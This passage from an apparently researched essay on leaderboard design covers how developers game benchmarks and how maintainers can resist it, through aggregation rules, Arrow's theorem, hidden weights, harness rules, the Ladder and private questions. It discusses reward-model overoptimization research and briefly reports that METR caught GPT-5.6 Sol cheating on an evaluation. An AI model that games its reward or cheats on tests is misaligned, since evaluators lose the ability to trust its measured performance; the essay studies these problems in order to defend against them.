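Using a known result about elections, they prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count and mean win rate. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This is little comfort to a maintainer, because the result concerns only the worst case. When all tasks take equal effort, a fast algorithm can find a set with at most one and a half times the minimum number of tasks,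 plus one. Gordienko and colleagues calculated the exact minimum for thousands of models, and all their computations took about two hours on a laptop. A developer who doesn't mind some wasted effort can also skip the calculation and train on every task.

Under the mean, even the calculation is easy. The developer lists the possible gains from largest to smallest, G₁, G₂ and so on, and needs the smallest number of tasks k for which

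G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ mΔ,

where m is the number of tasks and Δ is how far the model's mean lies below the leader's. In the example, mΔ is 4 × 8.75, or 35 points, and the first task alone offers 40.

Gordienko and colleagues calculated this minimum for each of 22 models on MMLU, using HELM's results, and for each of 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), using the Open LLM Leaderboard's results. They assumed that training on a task produces a perfect score. They counted a tie for first place as success, so X would need only two tasks under mean win rate. The table gives the median number of tasks for all models and for the quarter with the highest mean scores.

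| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects), all models | MMLU, top quarter | BBH (24 tasks), all models | BBH, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 6.5 | 13 | 9 |
| Median | 23 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 21 | 22 | 18 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 18 | 12 | 12 |

The figure of 22 out of 24 tasks is for a middling model. Suppose the leader beats 95% of the other models on an average task, while a middling model beats half of them. If the developer trains the middling model on a share f of the tasks, its win rate becomes 0.5 + 0.5f. This reaches 0.95 when f is 0.9, which means 22 of the 24 tasks. The leader's win rate hardly falls, because only one more model beats it. But a developer who wants first place will usually start with a strong model, so the top-quarter columns matter more to a maintainer. In those columns, the developer still has to train on the most tasks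 to reach first place under mean win rate, though on MMLU this is only three more subjects than under pairwise majority.

By the study's definition, a model never needs more than about half the tasks when scores are combined by median or pairwise majority. A model that comes top on half of them at least ties with every rival under pairwise majority, and its median is also high. Under pairwise majority, the typical model needs the maximum on both suites, which is 12 tasks on BBH and 29 subjects on MMLU.

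The rules also differ in how many challengers can win with little training. On MMLU, two challengers would come first under the mean after training on at most five subjects, one would under the median, and none would under mean win rate or pairwise majority. With only 22 models, these counts are too small to generalise from. On BBH, about 1% of models could come first by training on at most five tasks under the mean or median, compared with 0.5% under mean win rate and 0.3% under pairwise majority. Pairwise majority is therefore slightly harder than mean win rate to game with a handful of tasks, although a typical model would need far more training under mean win rate.

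#### What the study assumes

The mean looks weak here because the example assumes a perfect score after training. If training lifts X only to 81 on each task, just above Y, X must be trained on all four tasks to come first under the mean, but still on only three under mean win rate. Small gains have little effect on the mean, whereas mean win rate limits the effect of large ones. On GSM8K, the largest sign of inflation in the comparison with fresh problems was about 8 points. Deliberate training on answers could inflate scores by much more, so the better rule depends on which kind of gaming the maintainer expects.

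Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task brings a perfect score on it and neither harms nor improves performance on other tasks. They describe their assumptions as deliberately favourable to the developer, but ruling out improvement on other tasks is unfavourable. If training on the first task also raised X's scores by six points on the other three, X would beat Y on all four, and training on one task would be enough under every rule. Some spread is likely on MMLU, because all 57 subjects use four-option questions and practice on one subject is also practice on the format of the rest. In the 2025 translation competition, training on one reward seems to have raised scores on several metrics. The study's counts are therefore a poor guide to how well a rule resists tricks that work across a whole suite.

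Counting tasks also makes sense only if a developer has to obtain or train on each one separately. MMLU's subjects are all in one public dataset, so a developer who has one subject's questions has the rest too. Having to train on 44 subjects instead of 16 may do little more than lengthen the training run, though it could make the training easier to detect. The study repeated the analysis, measuring effort by the number of questions, and mean win rate still required the most, at 60% of all MMLU questions for a typical model, compared with 16% under the mean. Mean win rate's advantage would matter more in a suite whose parts come from different organisations and include private tests.

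### Rankings that depend on who else enters

The study also keeps the list of models fixed. Under mean win rate, a developer can game the ranking by adding models to it. Suppose X's developer has trained on the first task only, and X has a mean win rate of 62.5% to Y's 87.5%. The developer then adds three models that each score 90 on the first task and 60 on the others. On the first task, X beats all five other models, but Y now beats only Z. On each of the other tasks, Y beats five models and X beats four. X's mean win rate is now 85% (17/20) and Y's is 80% (16/20). Without the added models, the developer would have had to train X on two more tasks to overtake Y. With them, mean win rate no longer protects Y better than the mean does.

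A leaderboard where anyone can submit models is the most exposed to this trick. The maintainer could limit entries, or calculate every model's win rate against a fixed panel of reference models. With a fixed panel, a new entrant cannot change the order of the others. But new models eventually beat every panel member on every task, and the maintainer then has to choose a new panel.

Rankings can also change without any bad intent. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with three models and nine tasks, in which the first two models tie with ten wins each. A fourth model is then added, without changing the order of the original three on any task. The first model now has 16 wins (the paper prints 17, a slip that does not affect the result) and the second has 19, so the second now ranks above the first.

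Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same problem in HELM's MMLU results. On the world history questions, they ranked 15 models by their average position on accuracy, speed and answer length. When they added Llama 2, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind two models it had beaten. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed ranking but not GPT-3.5's. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. HELM switched from mean win rate to a plain average partly because a model's win rate depended on which other models were included.

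#### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. In benchmark terms, if there are at least three models, no rule that uses only the rankings on the separate tasks can meet all of these conditions:

1. It produces a consistent overall ranking, whatever the separate rankings are.
2. If A beats B on every task, A also ranks above B overall.
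3. No single task always decides the overall order.
4. The order of A and B depends only on how A and B compare with each other on each task.

Mean win rate and the Borda count violate the fourth condition, as the examples show. Pairwise majority satisfies it, but sometimes fails to produce a ranking at all. On MMLU's formal logic questions, *Beyond Arrow* compares three models on three metrics:

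| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

If shorter times and answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to one of the others, so comparing them in pairs by majority of metrics produces no overall winner. HELM's results contain at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

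Arrow's theorem is less discouraging in practice because it requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, and real metrics often agree. Gordienko and colleagues examined 83 groups of models and 42 combinations of metrics on each MMLU subject. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% when the rankings were random. The ranking was always consistent with three accuracy metrics, but those metrics differ only in how strictly they treat the wording of an answer. With one accuracy metric, time and length, it was consistent in 81% of cases. Most of the groups were small (60 of the 83 contained three to five models), and a long leaderboard offers more chances for a cycle.

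*Beyond Arrow* also explains one way consistency can arise. Suppose a designer can arrange the models in a line, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that each metric's scores peak at one point and fall with distance from it. Economists call such rankings single-peaked. With an odd number of metrics, pairwise majority then always gives a consistent ranking, even if different metrics rank different models first. On MMLU's questions about ageing, for example, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The GPT-4 version with the shortest answers beat each of the other models on two of the three metrics, so it was the clear overall winner.

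When pairwise majority gives no full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, the maintainer can publish a shortlist, which is the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public repository for machine-learning research, they obtained a full ranking for 40 and a clear winner for another 21. For 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist excluded at least one model. Publishing a shortlist is reasonable when the data don't support an order among the leaders, but developers will still want their models to be on it.

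### Diverse tasks and unstable totals

Arrow's theorem does not apply to the arithmetic mean, which uses the size of the scores and not just their order. Under the mean, adding a model never changes the order of two others. But the mean requires points on different tasks to be comparable. If models' scores range from 20 to 90 on one task and from 70 to 75 on another, the first task will decide almost the whole ranking, even though the two have equal weight.

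Zhang and Hardt measured how fragile such totals are on seven suites of language and image tasks. They calculated the effect of replacing some of a task's right answers with random labels, which brings the models' scores closer together but should keep their order on the task the same. If half the labels are random, for example, a 20-point gap between two models shrinks to about 10. They then searched for the proportion of random labels in each task that would change the overall ranking most, and measured the share of model pairs that changed places. They also measured each suite's diversity on a scale from 0, where all the tasks rank the models identically, to 1, where the tasks' rankings are unrelated.

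More diverse suites were less stable, with a correlation of 0.96 between diversity and the share of pairs of models that could change places. SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and 12% of its pairs could change places. The Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and 54% of its pairs could change places. The 54% figure covers only the leaderboard's top 100 models, which were probably so close in ability that small differences between tasks mattered a great deal.

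Much of this relation follows from arithmetic. Halving the gaps between models on a task has the same effect on a mean as halving the task's weight, and weights help decide the ranking only when the tasks order the models differently. The main test also let random labels replace 99% or more of a task's answers, which is almost the same as dropping the task, and few maintainers would call that an irrelevant change. A milder test, which kept at least half of each task's labels intact, is more persuasive. In that test, 13% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still change places, and one model could move about 45 places out of 100.

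For rules based on win rates, Zhang and Hardt kept the top fifth of the models on each of 11 leaderboards and looked for weaker models whose inclusion would reorder them. The correlation with diversity was weaker, at 0.61. On more than half of the leaderboards, some top model could move by at least half the length of the top-fifth list. That can mean a move of only two places, because seven of the 11 leaderboards had just 26 models, which put about five in the top fifth.

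A designer who chooses measures because they give different information should therefore expect the total to depend heavily on how they are combined. The obvious response is to avoid publishing one fixed total. A maintainer can publish the scores separately, let users set the weights, or hide the weights from developers.

### Separate scores

In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) argue that no ranking can suit everyone, because people get different benefits from the same model. A programmer working on a multiplayer game may care most about speed, while a researcher who needs a record result cares most about accuracy. In one of their examples, a simple method reaches 81% on a task and the best large model reaches 92%. Some users would gladly take a small model that reaches 85%, but it would earn little credit on a leaderboard that rewards only the highest ranks.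 They recommend that leaderboards require developers to report each model's size, speed and energy use alongside its accuracy.

Their own evidence gives some reason to doubt that this will change what developers do. SNLI, a leaderboard for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, already reported each model's size but did not use it in the ranking. Most entries were still large models with over 85% accuracy. This is only one leaderboard, and developers might have submitted even larger models if it had not shown their size. But it suggests that developers respond much less to a number published beside the ranking than to one included in it.

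Readers and journalists can average separate scores into a single ranking in minutes or, even more easily, quote just one score. The maintainer can make averaging look less natural by reporting results in different units, such as dollars, minutes and error rates, but a determined reader can still convert each column into ranks and combine them with a Borda count. There is little evidence on how often the press builds such rankings. If one outsider's average becomes popular, developers will have a single target again, and the maintainer won't control its formula.

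A maintainer can still highlight the comparisons that don't depend on a formula. In the original example, Y beats X and Z on all four tasks, so all five rules put Y first. X and Z each do better on some tasks, so their order depends on the rule or the weights. In a diverse suite, publishing only the clear comparisons would leave many pairs unranked, which accurately reflects what the scores establish.

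### Weights chosen by the user

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also suggest letting each user set the weights and see the models rearranged accordingly. In the example, let w be the weight a user gives the first task, with the rest of the weight on the other three. X's total is then

60w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 15w,

while Z's is always 70. Users who give the first task less than a third of the weight will prefer X, and those who give it more will prefer Z.

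Ethayarajh later joined a team, mostly at Facebook AI, that put the idea into practice in a system called Dynaboard (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). Developers upload the model itself, and the platform runs every model on the same data and hardware. It measures accuracy or a similar performance score, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and combines them into a total called the Dynascore. Users can change the weight of each measure, and the ranking updates immediately. Developers cannot pick their best results from different versions of a model, because the platform runs the same version on every dataset. The platform also keeps older models, so it can run them on new tests.

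Dynaboard lets users change the weights, but it still needs a default ranking to show them first. The default puts half the weight on performance and divides the rest among the other measures, though the people in charge of each task can change these settings. Ma and colleagues defend having a default as long as users are free to change it. But it means the platform already supplies a single ranking, so readers don't have to construct one from separate scores. The default probably matters most for gaming, because it is the ranking that busy readers see and that journalists can cite without explaining their choice of weights.

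A maintainer could leave out the default weights and ask users to set their own before any ranking appears. Readers could still enter equal weights and publish the result. Developers could also publish rankings using weights that put their own model first, and any developer whose model leads on even one measure can find such weights. The platform could instead show how often each model wins across many random sets of weights. If it treated every possible division of the weight among the four tasks as equally likely, X would beat Z in about 70% of cases. Readers could then see how much the order depends on the weights, but sorting the models by that percentage would produce another single ranking.

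Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention two ways to set weights for a group of users, such as developers of mobile apps. A maintainer can ask these users how much they would pay for a faster or more accurate model, or infer their preferences from the models they use. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that usage data are often private and that people may choose models without full information. Rankings for several groups would spread model developers' attention more widely than one default ranking, provided the groups want different things.

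### Hidden or random weights

The remaining option is to keep a total but prevent developers from knowing its weights in advance. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies this in a model of employment with two tasks, where the worker knows which task takes less effort but the employer doesn't. If the employer announces how much each task will pay, the worker can concentrate on the easier one. A worker who dislikes risk and doesn't know which task will pay more will divide the effort more evenly. However, the worker then bears more risk, and in the working paper by Meyer, Ederer and Holden, the risk is also higher per unit of total effort. The published paper also finds conditions under which hiding the weights is better for the employer than announcing them.

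The argument depends on developers disliking risk. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort, and each unit raises measure A by 3 points or measure B by 2. If the maintainer announces that each measure has a weight of one half, the developer puts everything into A and gets a total of 15. If the maintainer instead tosses a coin after entries close to decide which measure counts, putting everything into A gives 30 or 0, which still averages 15. A developer who cares only about the average will therefore still put everything into A. One who wants to avoid a zero might put five units into each measure and get 15 or 10.

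Competition for first place can make developers seek risk. If a rival has 16 points on both measures, a developer that divides its effort evenly is certain to lose, while putting all its effort into A gives it an even chance of winning. Hidden weights may therefore encourage balanced work from a developer with a comfortable lead and risk-taking from those behind it. Ederer and colleagues' result concerns a worker's pay and may not carry over to a contest between companies. Hidden weights also do nothing against a trick that raises every measure at once.

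Readers may be able to work out fixed hidden weights if the maintainer publishes the separate scores as well as the totals. With six measures, the scores and totals of six models give six equations for the six weights. Rounding will make the estimates less accurate, especially if the models have similar strengths and weaknesses, but data from more models will help. The maintainer can prevent this by withholding the separate scores. Users would then have only an unexplained total, which still produces a single ranking, and they could not tell which model suits their work or whether the maintainer had chosen weights that favour a sponsor.

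The maintainer can avoid some of these problems by drawing new weights at random after each round of entries closes. It can then publish the weights without helping anyone prepare, and holding the draw in public makes favouritism harder. However, the official ranking will change between rounds even if no model has changed. Anyone who wants a steadier ranking can ignore the draw and average the published scores. If customers trust that average more than the official result, developers will train for the average.

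## Protecting the new measures from gaming

Developers will look for weaknesses in any suite, however well its designer has chosen and combined the measures. The designer can look for them first by trying to game the suite before launch. The remaining protections restrict which test conditions developers can choose, limit how much they learn from each score, and control whether they see the questions.

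### Gaming the measure before launch

To test a measure for gaming, one team tries to raise the score by any means it can find, while someone else judges the quality of the results and keeps the verdicts from the team. If the score rises but the independently judged quality does not, the measure has a weakness.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the model experiment at OpenAI for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Reward models predict what people will prefer, and developers use them to train chatbots. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its output the gold score. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its ratings of 90,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a proxy without using the gold score in the optimisation.

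They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training shifts the model towards answers that the proxy scores highly. Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it is

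KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d = √KL, and a gold score R that starts at zero, the results followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that gain. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

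| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A designer who stopped at ten answers would see quality rising and conclude that the measure was safe. The test therefore has to apply at least as much pressure as developers are likely to. The curve is credible within this setting because Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then used it to predict results up to n = 60,000.

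They attribute the fall in quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, since ordinary noise in the proxy would slow the rise but not reverse it. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the fall. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Using a larger language model did not increase gaming of the proxy, though they tried only two sizes. A penalty for moving far from the original model worked no better than stopping early.

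There is no reliable formula for how many human ratings a judge needs to withstand a given amount of pressure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for dataset size.

The same kind of curve appears when developers train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the independent judgement and found that the formula from reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

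These experiments probably understate the danger. The gold score in the 2022 study came from a model of the same design as the proxies, so both may have missed the same flaws that people would notice. The study also did not examine deliberate manipulation by the language model, and METR has since caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating.

The closest recent equivalents compared scores from COMET and from the Remote Labor Index's AI judge with human verdicts, and both found inflated scores. But translation researchers tested COMET after developers had used it for years, and nobody had deliberately optimised work to score well with the AI judge. None of the replacement benchmarks in the earlier cases seems to have had a published test of this kind before launch.

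A designer may pay a small team to raise the draft suite's scores, in order to count how many measures one trick can raise. The same exercise can test how much of a score gain is gaming. Experts grade the team's models on separate tasks without knowing which models they are grading. The designer records the suite scores and the experts' grades at several levels of spending to see how both change as spending rises, then compares them with the results for ordinary models. Suppose that an ordinary model that scores 10 points higher than another usually wins 65% of the experts' comparisons. If a model whose score the team raised by 10 points wins only 51%, most of its gain is gaming.

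Any automatic grader needs its own audit. Experts first judge the quality of a sample of work, including correct answers in unusual forms and poor work that looks convincing. The designer then counts how often the grader wrongly accepts or rejects work in the sample. The maintainer should repeat the audit for each generation of models, because stronger models make new kinds of mistakes, and should keep the details of any weakness in the grader private until it is fixed.

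### Fixing the test conditions

A developer who can choose the test conditions can raise a score without changing the model. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, shows how large the effect can be. A system plays unfamiliar turn-based games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

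On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two scores came from the same model but different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

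| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences within the last column mean little, and 99.9% is the best of six results.

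OpenAI had explained the likely cause five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and recommends that evaluators use them too.

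Both harnesses have legitimate uses. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other comes closer to what a customer gets. But if every developer supplies its own harness, the benchmark partly measures the harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a harness that Nvidia built took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level. Two models that both clear every level with such help may still differ a great deal without it.

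The immediate problem was that people compared scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with a score of 99.9%. TNW admits that its coverage, like that of others, compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The two models differed by 55 points under the same conditions, and the change of harness accounted for the other 37 points of the apparent 92-point rise. ARC Prize now reports the two results separately.

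The conditions also have to specify which system answers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 screened requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and either refused the flagged ones or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The evaluation company Vals AI gave Fable 5 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, when Opus answered the refused questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%, and the model fell from second place to 94th. The first score measures two models together, and the second is a poor measure of how much science Fable 5 knows.

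Before the first entry, a maintainer should publish the permitted tools, memory, prompts, spending and number of attempts, how refusals are treated, and which set-up produces the headline score. It must then update these rules when practice changes. ARC Prize's official testing policy limits a run to $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs cost more, from $17,332 to $49,791.

A public record of changed scores would also help. TNW cites Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five metrics in the Astra announcement after publishing it. The listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, set-up and run.

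### Limiting feedback

#### The best of many entries

Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good models, the number of private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena in early 2025, in a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Each model's true accuracy is 50%, so its score has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard errors above the mean. The best entry should therefore score about 53%, three points above the models' true score. Variants of one model tend to miss the same questions, which makes the gain smaller. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected gain is half as large. Each extra entry also adds less than the one before, and even 1,000 independent entries would gain only about five points.

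A developer can gain much more by using each score to design the next entry. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case for yes-or-no questions. The developer submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each set kept matches the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 random entries on 1,000 questions, the final entry would score about 71% without any knowledge of the subject, but 50% on new questions.

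#### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder algorithm, publishes a new score only when an entry is clearly better than the developer's previous best. They state it in terms of error rates. In terms of accuracy, it works like this:

1. The maintainer chooses a margin η, such as two percentage points.
2. It marks each new entry on the hidden questions but does not release the result yet.
3. If the result beats the developer's last published score by more than η, the maintainer publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. The first entry always gets a score.
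4. Otherwise, it publishes the old score again.

With a two-point margin and a published score of 60%, an entry that gets 61.5% receives 60% again, while one that gets 62.6% receives 62%. The published score can rise at most about 50 times in two-point steps, so most entries reveal almost nothing about the answer key. The proof works by counting every sequence of feedback a developer could receive and showing that a large enough test gives accurate scores for all of them at once.

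For k entries and n questions, with a suitable margin, the error in the best published score is with high probability at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

When a leaderboard publishes exact scores, the majority-vote method can produce an error proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of entries and n is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, going from 100 entries to 10,000 multiplies that error by ten but raises the Ladder's error bound by only about 12%. Halving the Ladder's bound takes roughly eight times as many questions.

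The Ladder's guarantee is weak for a benchmark of ordinary size. For 1,000 questions and 27 entries, Blum and Hardt's theorem gives a maximum error of about 31 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. They also prove that no method can reduce the worst-case error below the order of √(log k / n) for k entries and n questions, so the Ladder cannot remove all the luck in choosing the best of many entries.

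The Ladder did much better in experiments than its theorem guarantees. The version tested has no fixed margin and instead requires an entry to beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two. For example, if exactly one of the two models is right on 6% of 1,000 questions, the new entry needs a lead of about 0.8 percentage points, or eight questions. Under the majority-vote attack, scores published to five decimal places became badly inflated, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias.

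Blum and Hardt also applied this version to 1,785 entries from a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, and the ranking hardly changed. This suggests that the Ladder does little harm to an honest competition, though this one had little overfitting for it to prevent. They add that developers who look at a test score only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are unknowingly following the Ladder. That may partly explain why years of work on the ImageNet test images did so little damage to the ranking.

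The Ladder is vulnerable to developers who use several accounts, because each account gets its own sequence of scores. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a developer with 27 accounts would require 27 times as many questions. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each developer, which works however many accounts there are.

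#### The reusable holdout

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, including Hardt, published a related method called the reusable holdout. It needs a public set of practice questions and a private set of the same kind. For each entry, the maintainer compares the scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, which includes a little random noise, the developer receives the practice score. The developer could have calculated that score anyway, so it reveals almost nothing about the private questions. If the difference is larger, the developer receives the private score with some noise added, which counts toward a fixed limit on such answers.

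With a threshold of three points, a model that gets 71% on the practice set and 70% on the private set would receive 71%. A model that gets 80% on the practice set and 70% on the private set would receive about 70%, because the gap exceeds the threshold. Entries use up the budget mainly when they have overfitted to the practice questions, so honest developers can test often before the maintainer has to write a new private set. But the two sets have to be equally hard, so the method would not suit ARC-AGI-3, whose public games ARC Prize describes as harder than the private ones.

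A simpler way to guard against lucky entries is to retest the chosen entry on different questions. In its 2025 competition, ARC Prize showed live scores from one hidden set and reported the final results once, from another, after entries had closed. The luck that made an entry the best of 27 on the first set does not carry over to the second. This method requires a second set of questions that produces only one result per competition.

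All of these methods withhold information from honest developers too. A developer who has made a real one-point improvement may see no change in the score and abandon a good idea. The methods also work only if the questions and answers stay secret, since anyone who has them can calculate exact scores.

### Withholding the questions

Keeping questions private lets evaluators limit feedback and prevents most accidental contamination. ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), only the fully private set, which decides the competition, is in theory free from leaks. The other is "semi-private" because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the developer's computers.

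ARC Prize requires these developers to agree not to retain the tasks, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also monitors the gap between scores on the public and semi-private tasks. A narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked, but the gap also narrows when models master both sets, so this warning is least useful for the strongest models. The gap can also run in an unexpected direction. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, although ARC Prize considers the public games harder.

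Strict rules can leave a leaderboard without the model people most want to compare. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic kept all requests to the model for 30 days. A maintainer could avoid this problem by running models on its own computers, but few developers of leading commercial models would hand over their weights.

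Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from finding errors in them. Our World in Data notes that only 12 of FrontierMath's original 350 problems are public. Outside mathematicians therefore had little opportunity to find the errors that Epoch AI's review later uncovered.

#### The dispute over FrontierMath

Keeping a benchmark private protects it only if the people with access can be trusted. In January 2025 the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to funding that Epoch AI had not disclosed when it introduced the benchmark two months earlier. OpenAI had since announced a high FrontierMath score for its o3 model. In the discussion, Epoch's side said that it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to use the materials for training. One reader told Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse.

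Epoch AI's formal reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI had the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still developing when the dispute began. Epoch's project lead believed that OpenAI had reported the o3 score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on that set. OpenAI staff said they had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor o1.

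Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the questions, but even a written promise not to train on them would not have been enough to prevent gaming. A developer with the questions and answers can still test many versions of a model and release the one with the highest score, which is the best-of-27 problem again. It can also see which branches of mathematics the benchmark covers and prepare for them.

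The holdout set could detect only serious misuse. If a model scores about 25%, the standard error is 6.1 points on the 50 holdout questions and 2.7 on the other 250, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 6.7. OpenAI's advantage on the questions it owned would have to exceed about 13 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A holdout of 250 questions would reduce that threshold to about 8 points.

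ARC Prize has a stricter testing policy. It accepts money from AI companies but names every donor, gives sponsors no access to its hidden tasks, and excludes staff and board members from decisions about companies in which they have an interest. An outside panel of academics reviews the methods. A maintainer that cannot refuse a developer's conditions should at least disclose them before publishing any scores, have a written agreement that covers choosing between models as well as training them, and finish the holdout set first.

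### Renewing the questions

Evaluators can replace the questions regularly instead of guarding one set. According to Ulurmak and Kurban, LiveBench limits contamination by drawing on recent sources and marking answers objectively. A model cannot have learned the answer to a question about a document that did not exist when its training ended.

| | Private questions | Regularly renewed questions |
|---|---|---|
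| Contamination | Unlikely, unless someone with access leaks or keeps the questions | Unlikely for models trained before the questions or their sources appeared |
| Practice on the format | Still possible | Still possible |
| Checks by outsiders | Only by people the maintainer admits | By anyone, once the questions are public |
| Comparing models from different years | Direct, if the questions stay the same | Requires an adjustment for difficulty |
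| Main cost | Secure testing and trust in those with access | A constant supply of new questions |

A maintainer can keep each question set private while it is in use and publish it when it is retired. Outsiders then find errors, but only after the set has been used. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) favours a similar arrangement, in which the maintainer protects a changing pool of questions but publishes its procedures.

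Their model explains why secrecy alone isn't enough. The power of a question to separate leading models is

φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the leading models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked or become predictable. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability match. Privacy keeps z low, but c still rises until the question is too easy to be useful.

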